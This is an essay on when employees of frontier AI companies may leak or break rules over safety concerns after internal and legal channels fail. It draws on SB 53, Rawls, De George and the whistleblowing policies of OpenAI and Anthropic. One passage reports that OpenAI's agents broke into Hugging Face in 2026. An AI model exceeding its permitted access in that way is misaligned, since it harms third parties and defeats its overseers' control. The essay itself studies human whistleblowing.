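# When AI company staff have exhausted internal and legal channels for safety concerns

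## Background: AI company staff, their safety concerns and their duty of silence

Civil disobedience is the deliberate breaking of a law on grounds of conscience. Whistleblowing is the disclosure of an organisation's wrongdoing by one of its members. Theorists of both usually hold that a person must first try lawful and less harmful means, or have good reason to think them useless, before breaking a rule. Since about 2024, this last-resort condition has mattered in practice to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some of these employees believe that their companies are creating grave dangers. They have generally promised in writing to keep company information secret, and the law protects only some of the warnings they could give.

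### Who the staff are and what they know

SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The staff of these companies include researchers who design and train the models, teams who test them for dangerous abilities, security engineers, and many people whose work involves safety only occasionally. SB 53 reserves its special protection for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who discovers something alarming may therefore have weaker legal protection than a safety researcher who knows no more about it.

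Staff can learn of a danger early because the evidence starts out inside the company. Developers test their models before release and decide how much of the results to publish. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that the companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the protective measures work and how large the various risks are. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share any of this with governments and none to share it with civil society. Five of the thirteen still worked at one of the companies, and four of those five withheld their names.

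Outsiders have gained some access since then, on terms that the companies set. After OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the software company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own staff investigated. OpenAI also allowed researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to examine the internal records, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since promised outside evaluators wider access. That narrows the gap between what insiders and outsiders know, but an employee on the right team will still usually see a problem first. That employee may see only part of the problem, however, and may read a frightening test result without knowing that another team has built a safeguard against it.

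Such worries are common among staff. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slower pace of development. Staff concerns differ in ways that matter legally. Many people at Google DeepMind object to current military uses of AI rather than to a future loss of control. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk, of specified kinds, that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A complaint about a lawful defence contract would rarely fit that definition.

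### Civil disobedience, conscientious objection and whistleblowing

The most widely accepted account of civil disobedience is the philosopher John Rawls's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* summarizes his definition as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change a law or government policy, by someone who accepts the legal consequences. Other theorists dispute nearly every element, including whether the person must act openly from the start, and many extend the idea to protest against institutions and practices beyond government.

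On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, police arrested four people for blocking the front doors of its San Francisco headquarters, according to Pho (2026), *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*. This was an example of what theorists call indirect civil disobedience, because the protesters did not object to the law against obstructing a doorway but broke it to protest something else. An outside group, Stop AI, led the protest, although AI researchers joined it, according to Katsuyama (2026), *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. Employees have used the same method. In April 2024 police arrested nine Google workers who had occupied company offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with Israel.

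Conscientious objection is the refusal to follow a rule or instruction because of personal opposition to it. The objector mainly wants to stay out of something, whereas the civil disobedient wants to change it. Sofia Liguori was a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London who worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes how Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April 2026, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Taking leave was a quiet form of objection because it did not openly defy an instruction, but Liguori's resignation letter to colleagues gave the reasons in full.

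Some of those colleagues want a right to refuse openly. Many countries exempt conscientious objectors from certain duties in the armed forces and health care, but AI engineers have no such general exemption. Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that staff at DeepMind's London office, which employs about 1,200 people, would soon vote on forming a union. The organisers want an agreement that lets members decline projects on ethical grounds. According to employees, management's position is that a union may legally bargain over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts people work on.

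Under the standard definition, from *Organizational dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985), whistleblowing occurs when current or former members of an organisation disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act on the information. The definition covers conduct that is wrong but legal, which is important for AI because few specific laws yet exist. It does not specify the recipient, so a report to a regulator and a leak to a newspaper can both qualify. William Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, called for independent oversight in written testimony to a United States Senate judiciary subcommittee in September 2024. Saunders attributed the resignation to a loss of faith that OpenAI would, by itself, make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

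The three practices overlap. Saunders blew the whistle without breaking any law, but Edward Snowden, a contractor, broke the law in 2013 when he leaked classified files on surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Some theorists count his leaks as civil disobedience because he took responsibility for them afterwards. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, class leaks as uncivil disobedience because they begin in secret, and treat whether they are justified as a separate question. Deciding which label fits an employee's act therefore does little to settle whether the act was right.

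### What binds staff to silence

The most direct restraint is the confidentiality clause, a promise not to reveal the company's non-public information. It usually outlasts the job, and a company can sue over a breach. Hilton and colleagues complained that such agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Statutes can partly override these promises. In Britain, for example, the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term that purports to stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, a report that employers are forbidden to punish.

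Trade secret law applies whether or not a person has signed anything. In the United States, it protects information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training methods easily fit that description, and a company could argue that some test results do too. The owner can sue over a disclosure, and deliberate theft of a trade secret is a federal crime. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes an exception for a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The exception does not cover disclosures about dangers that violate no law, or disclosures to journalists.

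Non-disparagement agreements go further by forbidding criticism even when it reveals nothing confidential. The best-known case is Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who left in 2024. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that, to keep nearly $2 million in shares, Kokotajlo had to give up the right to warn the public by signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

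Google DeepMind's contracts also contained a lifelong clause, and the company's position shifted within weeks of Liguori making the terms public. On 5 November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that new hires would no longer face restrictions after leaving, while existing contracts stayed as they were. A day later, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reported that a Google executive had told British staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after they leave. That promise left the clause in place and offered nothing to current employees. By 1 December, according to Steinhorn, the company was considering amending the old contracts.

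Two further pressures make speaking out risky, though neither legally restricts speech. Most American employees work at will, so either side may end the job at any time for any lawful reason, and the employer need not explain a dismissal. Someone who suspects retaliation must therefore show that the dismissal had an unlawful motive, even though the company may give another reason or none. This difficulty has already arisen at OpenAI, where the dismissal of three safety employees in autumn 2026 remains in dispute. British employees can challenge an unfair dismissal once they have served a qualifying period.

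The other pressure is unvested equity. AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares or rights to shares, which vest, or become the employee's own property, in instalments over several years. People who resign or lose their jobs ordinarily forfeit whatever has not vested. Kokotajlo's case was more unusual because the shares at stake had already vested. Quartz reported in June 2024 that OpenAI staff who declined to sign the company's agreements lost their equity. The first principle that Hilton and colleagues asked companies to adopt would end that practice by barring companies from interfering with "any vested economic benefit" over criticism about risk. It would not prevent the ordinary forfeiture of unvested shares, which can cost a senior researcher a great deal of money even if no manager makes a threat.

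### Protected reports, unprotected acts and broken rules

Suppose a covered employee at a frontier developer has a test report suggesting that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the company intends to release the model anyway. The employee could send the report to California's attorney general. If the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's conduct creates a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, sending the report is a protected disclosure, and SB 53 forbids the company to retaliate even if the belief proves wrong.

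The employee could instead resign and say publicly, without revealing the report, that the company is moving too fast. This is generally lawful if they have not signed a non-disparagement clause, but no whistleblower statute is likely to help if the company responds by cutting off contact or warning others against them. Someone who signs an open letter while still employed is in a similar position. American labour law protects some joint action by employees over their working conditions, but a letter about dangers to the public is less likely to qualify than one about pay.

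Several of the best-known protests by AI staff were lawful but unprotected. More than 600 Google employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against the Pentagon contract. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes making the case against the same deal to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and then writing directly to a chief executive. Google signed the deal, and Turner resigned and published the story.

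Or the employee could give the test report to a newspaper. That would breach the confidentiality clause, might breach trade secret law, and would probably fall outside SB 53's protection, because the statute only covers reports to particular recipients. Someone who breaks a non-disparagement clause, as Liguori did, commits no crime but risks a lawsuit. Liguori described always having been ready to lose the job, but told Breese that "being sued by Google is different". Such a breach of contract is not civil disobedience on Rawls's definition, because it breaks no law. But the person is still breaking a rule for reasons of conscience, which raises the same question of justification.

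The last-resort condition applies mainly to these rule-breaking acts. An employee who resigns or reports to the attorney general has broken no promise and needs no special excuse, though fairness to colleagues may be a reason to raise the matter with them first. Employees cannot always tell beforehand whether an act breaks the rules, because a court may later hold that a clause was void or that a seemingly protected report went to the wrong office.

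### The routes

Before anyone breaks a rule, the following routes are the ones to consider, in this order:

1. Managers, together with any internal safety, legal or anonymous reporting line, can change a decision fastest.
2. The board of directors has authority over the executives whose decisions may be the problem.
3. California's authorities, above all the attorney general, can receive reports that SB 53 protects.
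4. Federal agencies, Congress and foreign regulators such as the European Union's AI Office have powers that California lacks, with protection that varies by country and subject.
5. Lawful public statements, including open letters and public resignations, reach everyone else without disclosing confidential information.

On the strictest reading, someone has exhausted these routes only after trying every one. Hilton and colleagues asked companies not to punish staff who make risk-related confidential information public "after other processes have failed", and accepted that concerns should go first through an adequate anonymous process where one exists, but they did not define failure. Google's petitioners got no satisfaction from Pichai. Turner got a hearing from senior people and lost the argument. Neither experience clearly amounts to a failed channel, or would clearly excuse a person from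 going on to the board or a regulator. Some routes may also be open in name only, because nobody there has the power to act or because the people who run them are the ones whose conduct is in question.

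## What the last-resort condition requires

Philosophers developed the last-resort condition for citizens who face an unjust law and for employees who find that their firm's product is dangerous. A safety researcher at a frontier developer resembles both, and the two literatures differ on how much a person must try first.

### How many attempts are enough

In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls supposes that the dissenters have already made normal appeals to the political majority in good faith and that these have failed. Political parties have been indifferent, and attempts at repeal and lawful protests have had no success. Since civil disobedience is a last resort, Rawls writes, the dissenters should be sure that it is necessary. Rawls adds that they need not have exhausted every legal means. Nobody could meet that condition, because in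 a free society a person can always make another speech or send another petition. If past attempts have shown the majority to be "immovable or apathetic", a reasonable person may conclude that more of them would be fruitless.

The last-resort condition does not require employees to exhaust every channel. An employee who has sent four detailed warnings to a manager and received no answer gains nothing by sending a fifth. But one ignored email does not show that a manager cannot be persuaded, and a complaint sent only to create a record for later is not a good-faith appeal.

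Rawls also treats the condition as a presumption that can give way in extreme cases. If a legislature outlaws the religion of a weak and defenceless minority, for example, nobody could expect that sect to try normal political procedures first, because the majority has already shown that it is hostile. AI staff could not easily rely on this exception, because a company that releases a dangerous model through haste or optimism has shown bad judgement but has not shown that it would refuse to listen.

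Kimberley Brownlee, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, distinguishes two ways an attempt can be fruitless in an *Expert Report* for a court case involving two climate activists (Brownlee 2023). An absolutely futile act could never achieve its aim, as standing on one's head could never cure cancer. A relatively futile act might work in principle, but too slowly to avert the crisis. Someone who throws buckets of water at a burning house one at a time may eventually put the fire out, but by then the house will be gone. Brownlee argues that relative futility is the right test, because a test of absolute futility would rule out all civil disobedience in a democracy, where people can always vote. The argument has philosophical rather than legal weight, because the court accepted as evidence only portions of an earlier part of the report, on the history and function of civil disobedience.

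Relative futility fits the pace of AI development because a board that meets every three months cannot stop a release planned for next week. But the test depends on an estimate of how fast the danger is growing, and staff and their companies often disagree about that. Someone who expects a catastrophe within two years will find almost every institution too slow. The estimate therefore has to rest on something other people can check, such as a release date or a test result, and not only on a private forecast.

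Brownlee also counts other people's failed attempts. If many attempts have failed, one more will too, so a first-time dissenter is in the same position as a veteran. By this reasoning, a Google employee who objected to the Pentagon contract after the petition to Pichai did not need to start another. But the concern has to be the same. The outcome of a petition about a military contract is little evidence of how the same executives would respond to signs that a model could help make a biological weapon.

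The business ethicist Richard De George set stricter terms for employees. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* lists five criteria:

1. The organisation, through its product or policy, will do serious harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat and the objection to an immediate superior, and has concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
3. The employee has exhausted the other internal procedures, or at least has used as many as are reasonable given the danger to others and to the employee.
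4. The employee has, or has access to, evidence that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer.
5. The employee has good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at a reasonable cost.

In De George's scheme, the first three criteria make disclosure permissible and the last two make it a duty. Novakovic (2023), in *Corporate whistleblowing*, words the third criterion more strictly. The employee should take the complaint through every level of management and then, where needed and feasible, to the directors, with no exception for danger. Suppose a researcher learns that a hazardous model will be released in four days. The researcher could email the board, but the directors will not meet for a month. Under Novakovic's wording, the researcher should still write to them first, whereas under TU Delft's, the danger to the public could excuse skipping the board. TU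 Delft's wording is more defensible, because Novakovic's would sometimes oblige people to wait until the harm had happened.

Novakovic lists the evidence criterion among the conditions for permission, which is the safer course for AI staff because outsiders can rarely check a claim about an unreleased model without documents. Rawls has a similar concern and would mostly confine civil disobedience to clear violations of basic liberties. He would exclude economic policy, where judgements depend on speculative theory and extensive statistics, and where self-interest and prejudice are hard to rule out. A forecast that AI will escape human control looks more like a judgement about economic policy than a judgement that a law denies people the vote. A test in which a model gave usable instructions for making a pathogen is closer to the clear cases. Brownlee is more permissive and accepts constrained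 disobedience against harms that have not yet happened, if waiting would make them irreversible.

Following the steps can take years. Jeff Morris, who worked at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, learned that its financial planners were giving elderly customers harmful advice. According to Novakovic, Morris spent five years trying to get the bank and the financial regulator to act before going to the press in 2013. The disclosure helped bring about a national inquiry into the financial industry, but Morris lost his job, and his family left under the financial strain. Novakovic presents Morris as having taken every necessary precaution, but customers remained exposed during those years. Five years would cover many generations of AI models.

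Michael Davis, a philosopher of professional ethics, doubts that the standard theory fits real whistleblowing. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, he argues that the exceptions "swamp the rule". For example, whistleblowers often fail to prevent the harm, which makes De George's fifth criterion hard to meet. Davis would base the duty to speak on complicity, meaning the person's own contribution to the wrong. Defenders of the standard theory reply that he misreads its model cases, such as the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Complicity explains why someone who built a dangerous system might feel bound to speak when a better-placed outsider would not, but it does not show that the builder may skip a channel that would have worked.

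### When lawful means do more harm

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz denied that breaking the law must always be a last resort. In a 1979 essay that Bedau (1991) reprinted in *Civil Disobedience in Focus*, Raz compares a miners' march through London that illegally obstructs the roads with a long, lawful miners' strike, which could easily do more damage. Raz accepts that lawbreaking does a harm that lawful protest doesn't, because it sets a bad example even when the act is right. But this is only one harm among many, and Raz concludes that people should sometimes prefer civil disobedience even when a lawful method would succeed.

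AI company staff face similar choices. A safety team that resigned together in protest would break no rule, but it could leave a dangerous model without the people who understand its faults. Giving one test result to an official whom no whistleblower law covers might breach a contract but do far less harm. In other cases, the lawful route can do less harm. Publishing a report on how a model evades its safeguards could teach criminals to evade them too, and no later correction could undo that.

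Brownlee turns this concern about harm into a separate condition, parsimony. The act must be no more severe than is needed to avert the threat, and not significantly more severe than the threat itself. Meeting the last-resort condition therefore does not permit an employee to disclose everything. If one page of results would prompt a regulator to act, releasing a whole archive of internal messages would violate parsimony.

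Raz also distinguishes having a right to do something from its being the right thing to do. A right to free expression, for example, covers opinions that a person ought not to express. In a liberal state, which Raz defines narrowly as one whose laws adequately protect political participation, there is no right to civil disobedience. Disobedience may still be the right thing to do, but only if the cause is good, and people who reject the cause owe no special toleration to those who disobey. In *A desobediência civil como um direito de defesa em Rawls*, Dutra (2023) explores a reply on Rawls's behalf that treats civil disobedience as a right to defend one's liberties. That reply offers little to AI staff, who mostly want to protect other people from a risk.

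Raz's distinction matters to someone reviewing an employee's conduct. SB 53 gives covered employees a right in Raz's sense, because it protects a report to the attorney general whether or not the danger is real. An employee who goes to a newspaper has no such right. If the danger was imaginary, careful use of every earlier channel shows that the employee was conscientious and may reduce the blame, but it does not make the disclosure right.

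### Whether breaking a rule needs a special excuse

Rawls starts from a duty to obey the laws of a just democracy and asks when something else outweighs it. Many recent theorists doubt that such a duty exists. In 2012, Brownlee defended a right to act on sincere moral conviction, even in a reasonably good society, because the law burdens people too heavily if it always makes them set their convictions aside. On that view, a person can have a right to disobey without having tried everything else, although Brownlee's later court report keeps last resort as a condition for an act to be morally justified.

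Jubb (2019), in *Disaggregating Political Authority*, objects that almost any conviction could justify disobedience, so anyone with strong enough feelings could defy any regulation. At a frontier AI company, for example, one engineer may sincerely believe that a test result should be public, and another may believe just as sincerely that everyone should have the weights of the most capable models. A right based on conviction would cover both, so a reviewer also has to consider what each disclosure would do.

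The philosopher Candice Delmas goes further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that the usual grounds for obeying the law, including fairness and the Samaritan duty to help people in peril, also create duties to resist injustice when a society falls short of justice. That resistance may take uncivil forms, such as leaks. If Delmas is right, an employee who knows of a grave danger and says nothing may need an excuse as much as one who leaks. Of these grounds, the Samaritan duty most obviously applies to a warning about a dangerous model. But a rescuer has to choose a method that works and does not injure bystanders, so an employee with a duty to act still has to consider the lawful channels.

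Jubb defends Rawls against such critics by pointing out that Rawls meant the restrictions only for nearly just societies. A society fails that standard if its guiding principles favour narrow class interests, if the same groups bear the burden of injustice for many years, or if it denies some citizens their basic liberties. Jubb thinks very few present societies meet the standard, and cites four decades of growing inequality. In societies that fail it, Rawls recognises no duty to obey the law simply because it is the law. People still have to choose effective means and avoid unnecessary harm, so the last-resort condition still applies in a weaker form, as a rule against doing more damage than the cause requires.

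AI staff in California cannot ignore the United States' channels just because they think the country is unjust. Jubb also criticises Rawls for treating political authority as all or nothing, and contrasts the African National Congress's turn to sabotage under apartheid with the illegal campaign against Britain's poll tax around 1990. A yes-or-no judgement about a government's authority cannot deal sensibly with both cases. An unequal country may still have an attorney general who can handle a report fairly, and that is what matters to an employee deciding whether to send one.

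Doubts about the state do not release employees from a promise to their employer. Novakovic points out that breaking a confidentiality agreement can be right and still leave something to repair, perhaps with an apology or compensation. Innocent colleagues may also lose their jobs because of the breach. These concerns apply whether or not anyone has a general duty to obey the law.

Staff usually have less need to try other channels before refusing to do something than before disclosing something, because refusal keeps them from taking part in the wrong and reveals nothing to outsiders. Rawls says that a soldier need not carry out an inherently evil order while waiting for an appeal to higher authority, and that conscientious refusal often cannot wait for legal steps. An engineer told to disable a safeguard may therefore refuse first and complain afterwards.

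### What the condition is for

How far staff must pursue other means before breaking a rule depends on why they should try them at all. One reason is respect for fair procedures. Someone who benefits from a system of shared decisions should not discard it after losing. By this standard, staff have done enough once they have put their case properly to those entitled to decide and waited for the decision. A refusal after a fair hearing does not show that the procedure has failed. Turner, who lost the argument at Google after a hearing, had weaker grounds for breaking a rule than someone the company had ignored. But this reason carries weight only if the procedure is fair, and a hotline that exists to identify critics is not.

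Another reason for the condition is to avoid needless harm. On this reasoning, an employee has done enough when no remaining lawful route would reduce the danger with less harm, however many steps they have taken. They may be able to skip a slow committee. But if a regulator could still act in time, they may need to go to it even after completing every step in a company handbook that doesn't mention it. Rough probabilities can help in comparing the options.

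The condition also gives other people a chance to correct the employee's mistake. Raz notes that nobody's judgment of the morality of their own actions is beyond challenge, and Novakovic, drawing on the philosopher Matthew Pianalto, stresses that opponents can also give reasons and change their minds. For this purpose, the employee has done enough when someone well informed, and independent enough to disagree, has seen the evidence and the employee has taken their answer seriously. One conversation with the engineer who built a safeguard may achieve more than reports to five managers who do not understand the test. Other people's failed attempts do not count unless they presented the same evidence. The employee still needs this check when a channel is futile, because executives who will never change course may know a fact that shows the employee is wrong.

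The three reasons can support different actions in the same case. In the example of the covered employee with the test report about biological weapons, the head of safety might read the report and approve the release anyway because another team has added a filter that blocks requests about these weapons. The person entitled to decide has then heard the employee's concern, so respect for fair procedures favours accepting the decision, at least until someone more senior can review it. The chance of error is a reason to check the filter's test results before going further. If the filter turns out to be weak, avoiding needless harm favours reporting immediately to the attorney general, even though the employee has not yet gone to the board. It does not favour publishing the test report, which might help someone make such weapons.

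### From the state to the company

Rawls wrote about citizens and majorities, but a company's staff do not elect its executives, and the people who would suffer from a catastrophic accident have no vote in the company's decisions. It is hard to say whether an employee may break a promise of secrecy once internal channels have failed, or only after public authorities have failed too.

Internal failure alone is arguably enough because the employee made the promise of silence to the company, and the company heard the warning and did nothing. For this reason, De George's criteria require employees to go only as far as the board. Rawls's grounds for accepting a majority decision also do not apply, because neither the public nor the staff had an equal say. Rawls writes that membership of a private association creates obligations only if its ends are legitimate and its arrangements fair. The promise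 of silence that OpenAI asked of Kokotajlo would be hard to justify on those terms.

The political theorist Michael Walzer gives this position historical support in an essay on civil disobedience and corporate authority, included in Walzer (1973), that discusses the right to strike. According to Dissent's *More on Civil Disobedience*, its example was the sit-down strike of 1936–37, when car workers occupied their factories. A Harvard Crimson review of the book described its central claim as being that not every challenge to established authority is implicitly a revolution. People may defy a company without rejecting the state, so a company cannot demand all the deference that a democratic government can. Public authorities may also have no power to act, since much of what worries AI staff is legal.

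The opposing case also starts from the fact that a company does not represent the public, but concludes that the company's refusal therefore doesn't show whether the public would accept the risk. Rawls's dissenters had already appealed to the majority and failed, whereas an employee who goes to a newspaper after appealing only to the company has not yet tried anyone who acts on the majority's behalf. A public authority may be able to demand documents and hear the company's answer in confidence, and it can keep dangerous technical details from spreading. The law against stealing trade secrets also comes from an elected legislature, so someone who violates it defies a public decision as well as breaking a private promise.

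Rawls argues that disadvantaged minorities generally have only a natural duty to uphold just institutions, while better-off citizens who have used the political system to their advantage have also acquired an obligation to their fellow citizens. AI researchers with valuable shares and easy access to legislators are much more like the better-off citizens. They can hire lawyers and get meetings with officials, so it is fair to expect them to try public channels before concluding that those channels are closed.

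Both arguments are right, but about different acts. An employee is justified in taking a concern outside the company if internal channels have failed or there is good reason to expect they will, and may not need to meet even that condition when the law protects a report to an authority. Public disclosure of confidential material requires more. If an authority has the power and time to act, the employee should normally try it first, because a confidential report does less harm and lets officials find any mistake. If no authority has power over the danger, the employee cannot be obliged to wait for one. Internal failure is then a stronger reason to disclose, but the employee should still try a public statement that reveals nothing confidential before leaking.

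### A working standard

An employee meets the last-resort condition if they have tried, in good faith, every channel that could address the concern, except those they have good reason to believe would be futile or dangerous to try. Like Rawls, this standard does not require employees to exhaust every channel, and it takes the exception for danger from TU Delft's version of De George. The condition applies to each channel separately, so an employee turned down by Google's chief executive could not conclude from that alone that California's attorney general would refuse too.

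An attempt is in good faith if it reaches someone who can act, states the danger and the evidence plainly, and allows as much time for a reply as the danger permits. The employee must also be willing to be persuaded. An employee who loses the argument needs some further reason to consider the channel futile, for instance that the answer ignored the main evidence or came from the person whose conduct was in question.

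An employee has good grounds for judging a channel futile if the judgement rests on facts that a fair-minded colleague could check, such as the channel's legal powers, its timetable, who controls it and how it has responded to similar reports. General distrust of executives or regulators is not enough. Courts apply their own tests for when someone may skip a channel, so an employee can meet the moral standard but fail the legal one. Using a channel is dangerous if it would probably cause serious harm before it could do any good, for example by leading the company to destroy evidence or bring a release forward. The employee's own safety also counts, but discomfort alone does not. Legal protection against retaliation makes it harder to call a report too dangerous to attempt.

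Even when every channel is futile or dangerous, the employee has to guard against being wrong. A researcher may reasonably skip the board because its most powerful directors ordered the release, but can usually still ask a colleague on the safeguards team whether they have interpreted the alarming result correctly.

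## Raising a concern inside the company, up to the board

A concern raised inside the company often goes to the people who made the decision that worries the employee. How much an internal report counts towards the last-resort condition therefore depends on who receives it, how soon they must answer and whether anyone above them can overrule their answer.

### Managers and safety teams

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff should normally raise safety concerns during research, product development and launch discussions, because judging them takes detailed knowledge of the model. Managers must take concerns seriously and pass them on promptly. The company asks an employee who disagrees with a decision to consider whether the people who made it meant well, reasoned soundly and debated it properly. If so, OpenAI says, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone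 wrong. This test is fair for someone who took part in the debate, but a junior researcher who heard only the result would have to ask for the reasoning before applying it.

In California, a message to a manager can be a protected disclosure in its own right. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), lists the recipients the statute recognises: the attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over the covered employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. An email to the head of the team that tests models for biological risks would probably qualify, but a conversation with a friend on another team probably would not, even if the friend understood the danger better.

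Staff who are not covered employees under SB 53 depend on California's older whistleblower law, which protects them only if they reasonably believe that someone has broken the law. If they warn a manager about a dangerous but legal release, their only protection is the company's promise not to retaliate.

Informal warnings can go on for a long time. Some OpenAI staff raised concerns internally about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Someone reviewing such warnings needs to know what each one contained and who received it.

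### What the companies' reporting lines promise

OpenAI opened its Integrity Line in April 2024. Staff can report by phone or in writing, at any hour, and may stay anonymous. The company's Compliance team runs the line and can exchange messages with staff who report anonymously. OpenAI says it has no access to the metadata that could identify them.

The next steps depend on how Compliance classifies the report. If it concerns misconduct, such as a breach of law or an intentional breach of the company's AI policies, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days. It then checks that the investigators have no conflict of interest, gathers documents and interviews people, and normally updates the reporter within 30 days.

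OpenAI handles an "AI Safety Concern" more loosely. Compliance consults experts to find out whether the right decision-makers had enough information, and it may conclude that they did and end the review. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation. It promises to tell the reporter when the review ends but sets no deadline.

A researcher who believes that managers knowingly skipped a required safety test can report misconduct and expect news within about a month. A researcher who thinks the company ran the test but set the pass mark too low is raising a safety concern and could wait indefinitely, even though that problem may be more dangerous. Some cases could fit either category, because OpenAI lists non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework, its policy on testing for severe harms, as an example of a safety concern. In such cases, the employee should say in the report whether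 they think the breach was deliberate.

Compliance can also send a safety concern to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal panel that reviews major risks) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It does so "as appropriate", so the reporter has no right to insist. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the advisory group made recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate made the decision, and the board could reverse it. A complaint about a decision by the chief executive would therefore have to pass through employees who ultimately report to the chief executive before it reached anyone who could reverse that decision.

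AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, criticises the policy on similar grounds in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. It finds no clear separation between the people who handle reports and the company's lawyers, human resources staff and executives, and says the promise not to retaliate may be voluntary rather than legally binding. It also notes that OpenAI gives no assurance about attorney-client privilege, which lets a company keep communications with its lawyers out of court. If lawyers direct an inquiry, an employee who later sues may be unable to obtain findings that show the warning was right.

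The policy does have strengths. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it applies to any risk of harm to customers, third parties or society, without requiring a minimum number of deaths. Staff may also go to an outside authority without telling the company.

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes three routes for staff: an emergency alert system for incidents of harmful use, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy sets out the safeguards the company must have as its models become more capable. The anonymous channel runs on an outside provider's website, which staff can open from a personal device. Under the policy's October 2024 version, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, and reports about that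 officer's own conduct could go to the board. Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the post that month.

The anonymous channel is for reporting violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so it does not cover a concern that the policy itself is too weak. Staff could raise that concern in the general forum, but nobody would be obliged to investigate it. When AIWI reviewed the reporting policy that Anthropic later published, it could not yet tell how the policy fitted with the company's rules on other kinds of wrongdoing, or which contractors and research partners the policy covered. AIWI also questioned the legal basis for Anthropic's statement that the law protects people who report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy internally.

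Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI. xAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, that it had a policy but kept it private (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). Google's general code of conduct directs staff to a manager, human resources or the Ethics & Compliance team, which also runs a helpline. Without the policies, outsiders cannot check what reply these companies promise to someone who reports a dangerous model, or who can overrule the person who receives the report. Anyone judging whether an employee of one of these companies tried hard enough to raise a concern internally has to obtain the policy first.

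The Future of Life Institute also scored companies on whether they state publicly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports. According to AIWI, in the January 2026 edition Anthropic received 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI zero. A zero means the company has published no such assurance, but it does not prove that the company would enforce its agreements against a whistleblower.

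AIWI also says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's policy. AIWI has an interest in this finding because it campaigns for companies to publish these policies, but the problem is plausible. A hotline isn't futile just because an employee doesn't know about it, but a company that never explained its hotline to staff has a weaker complaint against someone who bypassed it.

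### The channel that SB 53 requires

SB 53 replaces some of these voluntary promises with legal duties, but only for large frontier developers, meaning frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet that definition. Whether others meet it depends on how much computing power they used in training, which they might not disclose.

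Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. Employees may use it to report, in good faith, a violation of the law's transparency rules or the kind of catastrophic danger they could report to the attorney general. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it need not share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in that report.

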